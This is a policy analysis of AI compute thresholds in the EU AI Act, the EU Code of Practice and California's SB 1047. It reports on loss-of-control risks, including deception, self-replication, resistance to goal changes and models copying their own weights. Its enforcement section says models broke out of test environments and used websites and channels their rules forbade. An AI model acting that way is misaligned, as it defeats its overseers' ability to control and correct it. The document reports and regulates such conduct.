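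The Commission explains the number only briefly in its questions and answers. It says that the threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models" and that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros. It names no models and refers only to "a handful of companies". The target was probably GPT-4 and models close to it. Gulf News reported during the talks that negotiators wanted to address concerns about powerful language models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups.

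### Was the threshold meant to protect small firms?

There is good evidence that the negotiators wanted to spare smaller companies. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the economic think tank Bruegel, warned that imposing every duty on every provider would strengthen the firms already in the lead. *A law for foundation models* also addressed competition, noting that GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars to train and that few companies could afford such a model. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, said that tiers would let competitors to the major companies emerge.

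This explains why the Act has two tiers better than it explains the level of the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would have spared more companies, but the negotiators chose 10^25. If they meant to shield European developers in particular, the protection was brief. Lexis+ reports that Epoch AI later placed Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral AI, above the threshold, along with systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

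European firms also disagreed with one another. According to Stanford CRFM's survey of positions in the last week of talks, Mistral complained loudly about the burden of the Act. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, favoured requirements on foundation models. Many small firms buy models instead of building them, and would benefit if the provider had to document and test its product.

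### Was it meant to measure market reach?

The definition of systemic risk includes reach, and Kutterer sees elements of the EU's laws on large online platforms in the deal. Stanford CRFM went further, proposing to put models in the upper tier only when they had a demonstrated impact on society. It suggested counting customers, queries, or the applications built on each model, and would have accepted other measures only if nobody could measure impact well enough in time.

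The negotiators considered reach separately from compute. The November draft had one threshold for capability and another for reach, and a model could qualify by meeting either. There was good reason to separate them, because a model's size does not determine how many people use it. In the final Act, the Commission can still designate a model partly because of its reach, but the 10^25 presumption concerns capability.

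### Known danger or uncertainty?

Neither the Act nor the Commission's explanation connects 10^25 operations with weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control, although Recital 110 shows that negotiators had these dangers in mind. Lawmakers may have thought models became dangerous at about that level, since GPT-4 had been on sale for nine months by then and people were already worried about it. But the threshold fell tenfold in nine days, which is hard to explain if it rested on an estimate of when a model can help with a pathogen or escape its developers.

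Uncertainty about the newest models is a better explanation. The November draft defined a systemic-risk model as one with high-impact capabilities whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer builds and releases it, and which may therefore raise systemic risks. The final definition omits those words, but recital 111 still includes the idea that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is in use. The Commission also says that the most advanced models may pose novel risks because they push the state of the art.

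The rule for changing the threshold also suggests that it is meant to track the most advanced models rather than a fixed dangerous ability. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art", which the Commission takes to mean that it should keep identifying the most advanced models. Such a threshold would normally rise as training runs grow. It might have to fall if developers learned to match the best models with much less compute, and Article 51 lists better algorithms as a reason for a change. A threshold tied to a fixed dangerous ability would not rise merely because better models had appeared.

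At a press briefing after the December deal, the Commission described 10^25 as an initial threshold that it expected to combine with other benchmarks, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The figure had not changed by 27 July 2026. If the compute used to train the largest models had kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would have needed to be between 4 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 by then to keep pace. It therefore probably covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced and whose abilities people have had years to study.

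## How the EU's Code of Practice narrowed systemic risk

The AI Act requires providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to assess systemic risks, but it defines those risks too broadly for anyone to test a model for all of them. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to specify which risks companies should look for and how, and the Commission appointed independent experts to write it.

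The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* that Meta refused.

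### Four risks for every signatory

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk, even if it doubts that the model poses them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop, acquire or use such weapons, or by making the weapons much more harmful.
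- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and creating or improving other AI models by itself.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

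The first three risks closely match the dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Manipulation is the main addition. The weapons entry is also slightly broader, because it covers accidents as well as misuse.

A signatory must then look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of possible risks that draws on examples such as major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to the environment. A risk counts only if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. The signatory also considers whether the harm would happen quickly or be hard to reverse, and whether it grows with the number of users.

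That definition excludes many risks because it requires a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities. Suppose a company finds that its new model unfairly favours some job applicants, but that much smaller models are just as biased. The company could argue that the bias is not specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out of the assessment. It could not use that argument to avoid testing whether the model can help with biological weapons.

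### One model, from notification to report

Suppose the developer of the earlier example model, which takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train, signs the Code, notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 September.

The developer must finalise its Safety and Security Framework by 29 March, four weeks after the notice. In it, the developer explains how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

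During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example by date, stage of development or training compute. The earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) suggested testing after every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better algorithms. On that schedule, the example model would have one to three such tests after it passed 10^25.

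The developer carries out a full assessment before releasing the model. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios for how each might cause harm. It then tests the model with up-to-date methods, such as red-teaming or experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected abilities. The developer combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and severe each harm is. These estimates can be verbal ratings such as "moderate".

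Next, the developer compares the results with risk tiers it has already defined. For each of the four compulsory risks, these tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a cyber tier might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without help. The developer must leave a safety margin because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do and users may find ways around its safeguards.

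If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must delay or restrict the release, or take other suitable measures. It must also add safeguards and assess the model again. Suitable safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's answers and giving access only to vetted users at first. The developer must also protect the model from theft, at least by a group comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and up to a million euros to spend. It can skip this protection if people can already download a more capable model, presumably because a thief would gain little.

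The developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by 1 September, justifying its decision to proceed and describing its tests. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim version. After release, the developer has two days to report that the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), and ten days for a death.

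Training compute matters mostly at the start of this process, when it determines which companies must carry out the assessment. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar use of compute as an initial filter. The model's capabilities and the company's own limits determine what happens next. The regulator has not set a common capability threshold for any of the four risks, so two signatories could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions about release.

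### How six risks became four

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
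| Manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | For potential consideration | An example in the search for other risks |

The drafters kept automated AI research as a risk but treated it as one way of losing control of AI. The original worry, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code*, was that AI doing AI research could greatly speed up development, with unpredictable results. The drafters also narrowed the manipulation risk. In the first draft it included lost trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge, but the final definition concerns deliberate attempts to influence people.

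The Code downgraded discrimination more than any other risk. The third draft put it on a list of risks for "potential consideration", along with privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. Companies had to assess a risk on this list only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's advanced capabilities. Oliver and colleagues said some of the risks they had moved were serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets dealt with them better.

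*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, disputes this reasoning. CDT argues that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and that a very capable model can amplify an old harm simply because so many products are built on it. CDT also rejects the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it.

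CDT found gaps in the other laws too. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The AI Act's own rules on high-risk systems might not help if the bias came from the underlying model, because a company that built a product on that model could do little to correct it.

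Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected as well, in the March 2025 letter to Commissioner Virkkunen.

Industry's influence is harder to trace. The drafters held workshops with providers and received 336 submissions on the second draft. Citing feedback, they made risk tiers optional outside the four main risks and dropped a requirement that companies define their tiers on a comparable scale. Both changes made compliance easier, but Oliver and colleagues do not identify who asked for them.

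The final Code partly addressed the critics' objections. Every signatory must search for other risks and document the search, and must consider capabilities that could cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights. But the drafters kept the test that CDT disliked most, so a company can still conclude that a harm is not specific to advanced models. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs urged the European Commission to make clear that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models.

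### Does the list show what legislators meant in 2023?

Parts of the 2025 Code's approach to systemic risk were already in the Act. Recital 110 mentioned weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and the Code took its requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities from the Act's definition.

But different people wrote the Code, and their job was to turn the legislators' description of what worried them into a manageable set of tests. They said they moved discrimination because other laws handle it better, which does not imply that legislators were unconcerned about it when they chose the 10^25 threshold. The lawmakers' letter to Virkkunen is evidence that at least some of them were concerned, though they wrote it more than a year after the deal and during a dispute.

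The four risks also resemble the four dangerous abilities that *Frontier AI Regulation* listed in 2023. Markus Anderljung, its first author, was one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter, although his group dealt with governance and another with risk assessment. The similarity may only mean that AI safety researchers had agreed on these dangers for some time. Either way, the similarity connects the Code's list to those researchers at least as closely as to the negotiators in Brussels.

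The Code is therefore good evidence of what a company has to examine today if its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It is weak evidence of why legislators chose that threshold, and it supports conclusions about their thinking in 2023 only for the dangers that also appear in the recital.

### A second number, 10^23

The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 introduced a lower compute threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, which a regulator must do before asking whether it poses systemic risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission thought it could not list every task a general-purpose model should be able to do. It therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, in text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

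Fairly small models can reach 10^23 operations. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with one billion parameters would do so after training on about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^23). PPC Land reports that the guidelines compare eight real models of 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The 10^23 figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. PYMNTS notes that a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify, however much compute it used. Providers of models between 10^23 and 10^25 have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but they do not normally have to assess systemic risks.

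Biden's order also used 10^23 operations as its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the match is a coincidence. The protein model ESM3 was above the American threshold, but it would not meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model because it does not produce ordinary language, images or video. A small chatbot trained with 2 × 10^23 operations would count as a general-purpose model in Europe but would not fall under the American biological threshold.

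The Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a threshold of one third of the compute used for the original model, or 3 × 10^25 operations for the example model. Fine-tuning usually adds only about one per cent, or 9 × 10^23 operations, so very few modifiers will count as providers. A fraction makes sense because the question is how much of the finished model is the modifier's own work.

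The rules for counting operations, which include a 30 per cent margin and cover some synthetic data, matter most near these thresholds. The third draft of the Code would have spared companies many of these calculations. Oliver and colleagues wanted a company to estimate its compute before any run it had reason to expect would exceed 10^25 operations, but not before further training of a model already above the threshold or far below it.

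### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office was adding 38 staff. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and people can report suspected violations through a new whistleblower tool. The Code's chairs had asked for a dedicated channel like this.

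The Commission's announcement listed the Code's four risks and added "threats to fundamental rights", as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also reported. The longer list fits the Act's definition of systemic risk better than the four risks alone, but the announcement did not change the Code.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself.

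The safety questions followed several incidents that look like loss of control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the requests to models that broke out of their test environments, and mentions OpenAI models that used websites and communication channels their rules prohibited. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself. Arab 48 reported that by October the Commission was reviewing companies' replies but had announced no violation.

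The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, mostly changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay weakens the drafters' reason for moving discrimination, because they had relied partly on those rules to deal with it.

The Omnibus added a ban to the Act on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, The Brussels Times reports. It applies regardless of how much compute was used to train the underlying model. The Code lists both harms only as examples to consider when looking for other risks.

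### Pressure to change 10^25

The Omnibus also left the compute threshold unchanged, although the Code's drafters had been asking for a change for a year. They had written the safety chapter on the assumption that it would apply to between five and 15 providers. In a July 2025 statement, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, letting companies contest their classification quickly, or adding thresholds based on capability.

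France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, but they hoped to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. He reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. A higher threshold would suit both sides, though a government protecting a local company might want it higher than a researcher tracking the frontier would.

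The Joint Research Centre, the Commission research service that published the proposal for benchmark-based capability scores, has also set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on classifying models. The Commission seems likely to address the compute threshold before the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that two months later the Commission still had not committed to a new figure, although tens of models were expected to pass the old one within months.

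## California's SB 1047: a threshold tied to named disasters

California was the next American government to try a compute threshold. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, three months after Biden signed his order. The bill used the order's figure of 10^26 operations but went well beyond its reporting requirements. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent a short list of disasters, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that did not.

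The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024). Legislators rewrote it several times over the summer, partly in response to lobbying after the vote. The final text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

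### Size or performance

As introduced, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or one that could reasonably be expected to do about as well on the usual benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024.

The second route accounted for better algorithms. By March, Wiener had reworded it to cover any model trained with enough compute to match what 10^26 operations could produce in 2024. This fixed a level of performance and let the compute threshold fall as training became more efficient. If developers later learned to get the same results from 2 × 10^25 operations, the law would have covered models trained with that much compute without an amendment. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering a threshold by formula for the same reason.

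However, a developer could not be sure before training how well a model would perform. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, the Senate Judiciary Committee asked who was supposed to decide which benchmarks counted. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the wording gave companies little or no certainty.

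### Size and cost

By the time an Assembly committee heard the bill on 18 June, a cost test had replaced the performance route. A covered model now had to use more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million worth of computing, at average cloud prices when training began.

With "or", a model that met either condition was covered, so the second condition could only add models, while with "and" it could only exclude them. Over time, better algorithms would have steadily widened the first definition, and cheaper chips would have steadily narrowed the second.

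How much the cost test mattered depends on the price of computing. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked this out in March 2024. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed Nvidia's H100 chip, a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent efficiency. Each chip then gets through 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes

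10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours.

At 2 dollars an hour, 10^26 operations would cost 69 million dollars. A developer would have to spend another 31 million before the law applied, enough to bring the total to about 1.44 × 10^26 operations. At 1 dollar an hour, the effective threshold would be 2.88 × 10^26. The two tests coincide at about 2.88 dollars an hour, and above that price the operations test determines whether the law applies.

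Clark also gave higher figures of about 104 million dollars, allowing for bugs and failed runs, and 119 million for the same run on older A100 chips. His price of 2 dollars assumed a bulk discount, and the bill's average market price might have been higher. So the cost test may have made little difference in 2024, but it would have mattered more each year if computing kept getting cheaper.

The table applies both definitions to four imaginary models, with costs at 2 dollars an hour.

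| Model | Computing cost | February definition | Final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $139 million | Covered | Covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 operations | $83 million | Covered | Not covered, because it cost too little |
| 9 × 10^25 operations, the earlier example model | $62 million | Probably covered, because it should perform about as well as a model at 10^26 | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, but a better method makes it as capable as a model at 10^26 | $14 million | Covered | Not covered |

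In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July to two investment firms that opposed the bill, Wiener (2024) said he had added the 100 million dollar threshold to avoid covering start-ups by accident. The final definition therefore combined a test aimed at powerful models with one meant to spare small firms rather than to identify dangerous models.

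### Fine-tuning, and who could change which number

Fine-tuning another company's model changes it, sometimes for the worse, so the bill had to say who was responsible for the result. An early version moved responsibility to whoever did the fine-tuning if it used more than 25 per cent of the original training compute. The June version replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and the final one added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than 10 million dollars. At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about 21 million dollars, so the operations test was the stricter of the two and would have remained so until the price of computing fell below about 96 cents an hour.

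Below those limits, the original developer could still have to answer for what others turned its model into. In its analysis for the June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that this was possible. It cited OpenAI's claim that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked specifications, which the committee did not entirely trust, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The fine-tuning threshold therefore divided responsibility between companies but was a poor guide to when a safe model becomes unsafe.

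The final text also defines "derivatives" oddly. AGORA's archived copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists fine-tuned copies as derivatives of the original model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that list leaves out a copy that someone fine-tuned for less to remove its safeguards. This was probably a slip, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

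The rules for changing the numbers were split in the same way as the definition:

| Number | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations for training | The state's Government Operations Agency, by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and every year after |
| 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning | The same agency, on the same schedule |
| $100 million and $10 million | Only the legislature, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation |

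A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations. Its nine members would have included an expert on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and one on AI safety. These specialties roughly match the harms the bill covered.

The agency would have had to make sure that the thresholds covered models posing a "significant risk" of those harms. It would also have had to consider how much compute had gone into any covered models found reasonably likely to cause them. It could have raised or lowered the thresholds based on the danger that tests revealed, whereas the EU's rule tells the Commission to keep its threshold in line with the most advanced models.

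But the agency could not have covered much smaller models by lowering the threshold, because the bill also exempted models that cost less than a set amount to train. If tests in 2027 showed that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone start an epidemic, the agency could lower the threshold to that level, but at 2 dollars per chip-hour those models would cost 35 million dollars to train and remain exempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the legislature might have to lower the cost figure if dangerous models became that cheap.

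### The named disasters

SB 1047 defined four kinds of "critical harm", each of which counted only if a covered model or a derivative of one caused it or materially enabled it:

- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyber attacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars in damage, and a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
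- a model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars in damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety are of comparable severity.

Biden's order had listed things a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, while California's legislators listed disasters and set a minimum size for them. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, thought the $500 million minimum for damage was a mistake because nobody can measure in a laboratory how much damage a cyber attack would do. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it wanted companies to address the ability to attack infrastructure regardless of how much damage an attack would cause. Developers would presumably have tested for abilities anyway and then argued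 about the likely damage.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May, Wiener (2024) wrote that anyone can use a search engine to find out how to make a bomb, but a model that designs a new biological weapon and plans how to use it adds to what people can already find.

The bill's first version had a broader exception, counting only harms that would be much harder to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, since the robot's maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The committee narrowed the exception to cover only information, which kept harm by autonomous models within the bill.

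That third harm is the closest the bill comes to covering loss of control, though it also covers some misuse. If the loss were large enough, it would include both a criminal directing a model to rob a bank unattended and a model robbing a bank against its owner's wishes. The February text was more explicit about the model acting on its own. It barred developers from starting training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" could use the model's dangerous abilities to cause a critical harm. The final text dropped that ban.

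People who worked on the bill described its purpose differently. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection praised it as a strong response to the risk, raised in an open letter by AI company employees, that people could lose control of AI systems and even go extinct as a result. Two months later, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that "Terminator" risks were not the focus. He instead named new pathogens and cyber attacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and said that Biden's order addressed the same kinds of risk.

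Wiener was answering a critic who had accused him of chasing hypothetical dangers, so he had good reason to stress the less speculative ones. His account fits the bill's opening findings, which mention weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks but not loss of control over a model. It fits the bill's definition less well and the bill's duties least well.

### What the duties were for

| Duty | What it mainly addresses | How |
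|---|---|---|
| Protect the model from theft and tampering | Misuse | Keeps copies away from criminals and hostile states |
| Be able to shut down training, the model and any copies the developer controls | Loss of control | Stops a model that misbehaves; would also cut off customers who misuse it |
| Write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol | All three | Sets out tests and safeguards in advance, and lets outsiders read them |
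| Test the model before putting it to use, and do not use or release it if the risk is unreasonable | Misuse and loss of control | Applies to use inside the company as well as public release |
| Hire an outside auditor every year and send the attorney general a signed statement | Visibility | Shows whether the company follows its own protocol |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Visibility | Tells the state about stolen weights as well as models acting on their own |
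| Protect employees who report dangers | Visibility | Covers dangers from smaller models too |

The full shutdown requirement is the best evidence that legislators took loss of control seriously. A company could stop a poisoner by closing his account, but the power to halt everything, including a training run, is most useful if the model itself is the problem. The requirement would not have affected copies that someone had stolen or downloaded, because it covered only models in the developer's control. Wiener included this limit so that developers could still publish their models.

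The list of reportable incidents covered both dangers. A company had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It also had to report stolen or escaped weights, a serious failure of its controls, and unauthorized use of the model to cause critical harm.

The safety protocol had to explain how the company would test whether its model could be used to create another dangerous model. This resembles the worry about automated AI research that the European code later placed under loss of control.

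The bill also covered computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It required cluster operators to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, ask what the computing was for, and be able to shut it down. Biden's order proposed reports only on foreign customers.

For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the threshold, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

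### From filter to presumption

Early versions of the bill exempted a developer from most duties if it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities in its planned model. It could do so, for example, by determining that the model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe. The developer had to consider this before training and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. With this exemption, compute would have worked as the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

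The Chamber of Commerce coalition objected to the exemption, calling it a catch-22 because a company has to train a model before testing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that a company only had to decide whether it could rule out danger, and was free to train the model under safeguards if it could not. The committee thought most companies would be unable to rule out danger.

The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June. It accepted the chamber's complaint and added that exempting some models made little sense because the bill assumed that any advanced model trained with enough compute was "inherently risky". This claim was stronger than Wiener's, and the committee itself had written a few paragraphs earlier that models at 10^26 operations might turn out to be "completely harmless", in which case the agency should raise the threshold.

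The final bill would have required every covered developer to write a protocol and hire auditors, whatever its tests found. But a harmless model would have needed fewer safeguards in practice, because the developer only had to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks.

### Wiener's defence of the number

The start-up investor Y Combinator objected that 10^26 might not reflect the abilities or risks of future models. In his July letter, Wiener replied that with this threshold, companies would not have to test many models already known to be incapable of critical harm. He said that developers had tested the models then on the market for highly dangerous abilities, and that none of those models had been trained with 10^26 operations.

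Wiener defended the threshold by pointing to the models it excluded, and did not claim that models became dangerous at 10^26 operations. His office had told the Senate committee in April that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations and showed warning signs but no dangerous abilities yet. Without testing, nobody could rule out such abilities in the next generation. In May, Wiener wrote that the next generation "probably won't" have them either, and that perhaps no model ever would.

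On this account, the threshold marked the scale beyond which there was no evidence. That is a sensible place to start testing, and it is close to the reported reason for the federal number. But the argument has two gaps. If the largest tested models had used about 10^25 operations, tests on them are weak evidence about a model trained with 9 × 10^25, which the bill would also have exempted. Neither can tests on general chatbots show much about a smaller model trained on viral genomes, for example.

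Wiener's argument would also have weakened over time as algorithms improved. What 10^25 operations could produce in 2024 is poor evidence of what they could produce in 2027. The original performance route had accounted for this automatically. In its place, Wiener pointed to the agency's power to update the threshold.

### Developers and investors

The Chamber of Commerce coalition made the strongest case against the threshold. It argued that the bill equated size with risk, and so burdened harmless large models while ignoring harmful small ones. It also expected any such threshold to be obsolete within a year.

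Other opponents objected less to the compute threshold than to the obligations and liability that came with it. Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know* (2024) that the bill regulated AI at the model level and made developers liable for what others did with their models. NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade association, said in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that no developer could certify a model as free of hazards if someone else might later remove every protection. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers called the bill's obstacles arbitrary in their reply to Wiener, a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

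Wiener answered that people could already sue the maker of any model, of any size, under ordinary negligence law, and that his bill made the standard clearer. He also thought that much of the criticism concerned firms the bill would not cover. It would not cover start-ups that trained their own small models, but it could still affect those that built products on large open models, because a developer worried about liability might stop publishing them. Lofgren similarly warned in her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that companies might not release models in California, as Meta had decided not to release some in Europe.

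### The veto

Newsom made the chamber's point about small models central to his veto message. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider how people used a system, so it would apply strict rules to a large model doing something trivial but not to a small one making important decisions with sensitive data.

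These different complaints call for different laws. Montgomery of IBM had made the complaint about uses to the US Senate in 2023. It faces the same difficulty, because rules on uses do not stop a criminal who already has the model.

Critics who objected that small models can also be dangerous agreed that the model itself can be the danger and disputed only the use of compute as the measure. Their objection clearly applied to the bill, which had no equivalent of the executive order's lower threshold for biology. Even the bill's original performance criterion would have missed a specialized protein-design model, because it used benchmarks of general ability.

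Supporters had already answered much of this criticism over the summer. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, had told legislators that the risks come from systems beyond a certain level of capability. Wiener had told Lofgren that the largest models had the greatest potential for both harm and benefit, and that California's legislature normally dealt with one problem per bill. The legislature was then considering about 30 other AI bills, on topics such as deepfakes and discrimination. On this view, lawmakers should fill a gap in SB 1047 with another law rather than leave the largest models unregulated.

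As with the biological tools, a compute threshold low enough to cover small specialized models would also cover university laboratories and start-ups, which both Newsom and the investors wanted to protect. Small models need some other test, such as one based on the kind of data they learn from, and Newsom was right that the bill lacked one.

The legislature was partly responsible for that weakness. The February version of the bill would have covered a small general model that performed as well as the largest ones. By August such a model was exempt, because the legislature had replaced the performance test with a cost test to help start-ups, and the agency that could have lowered the compute threshold could not change the $100 million cost threshold.

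## California's SB 53: the same number with transparency duties

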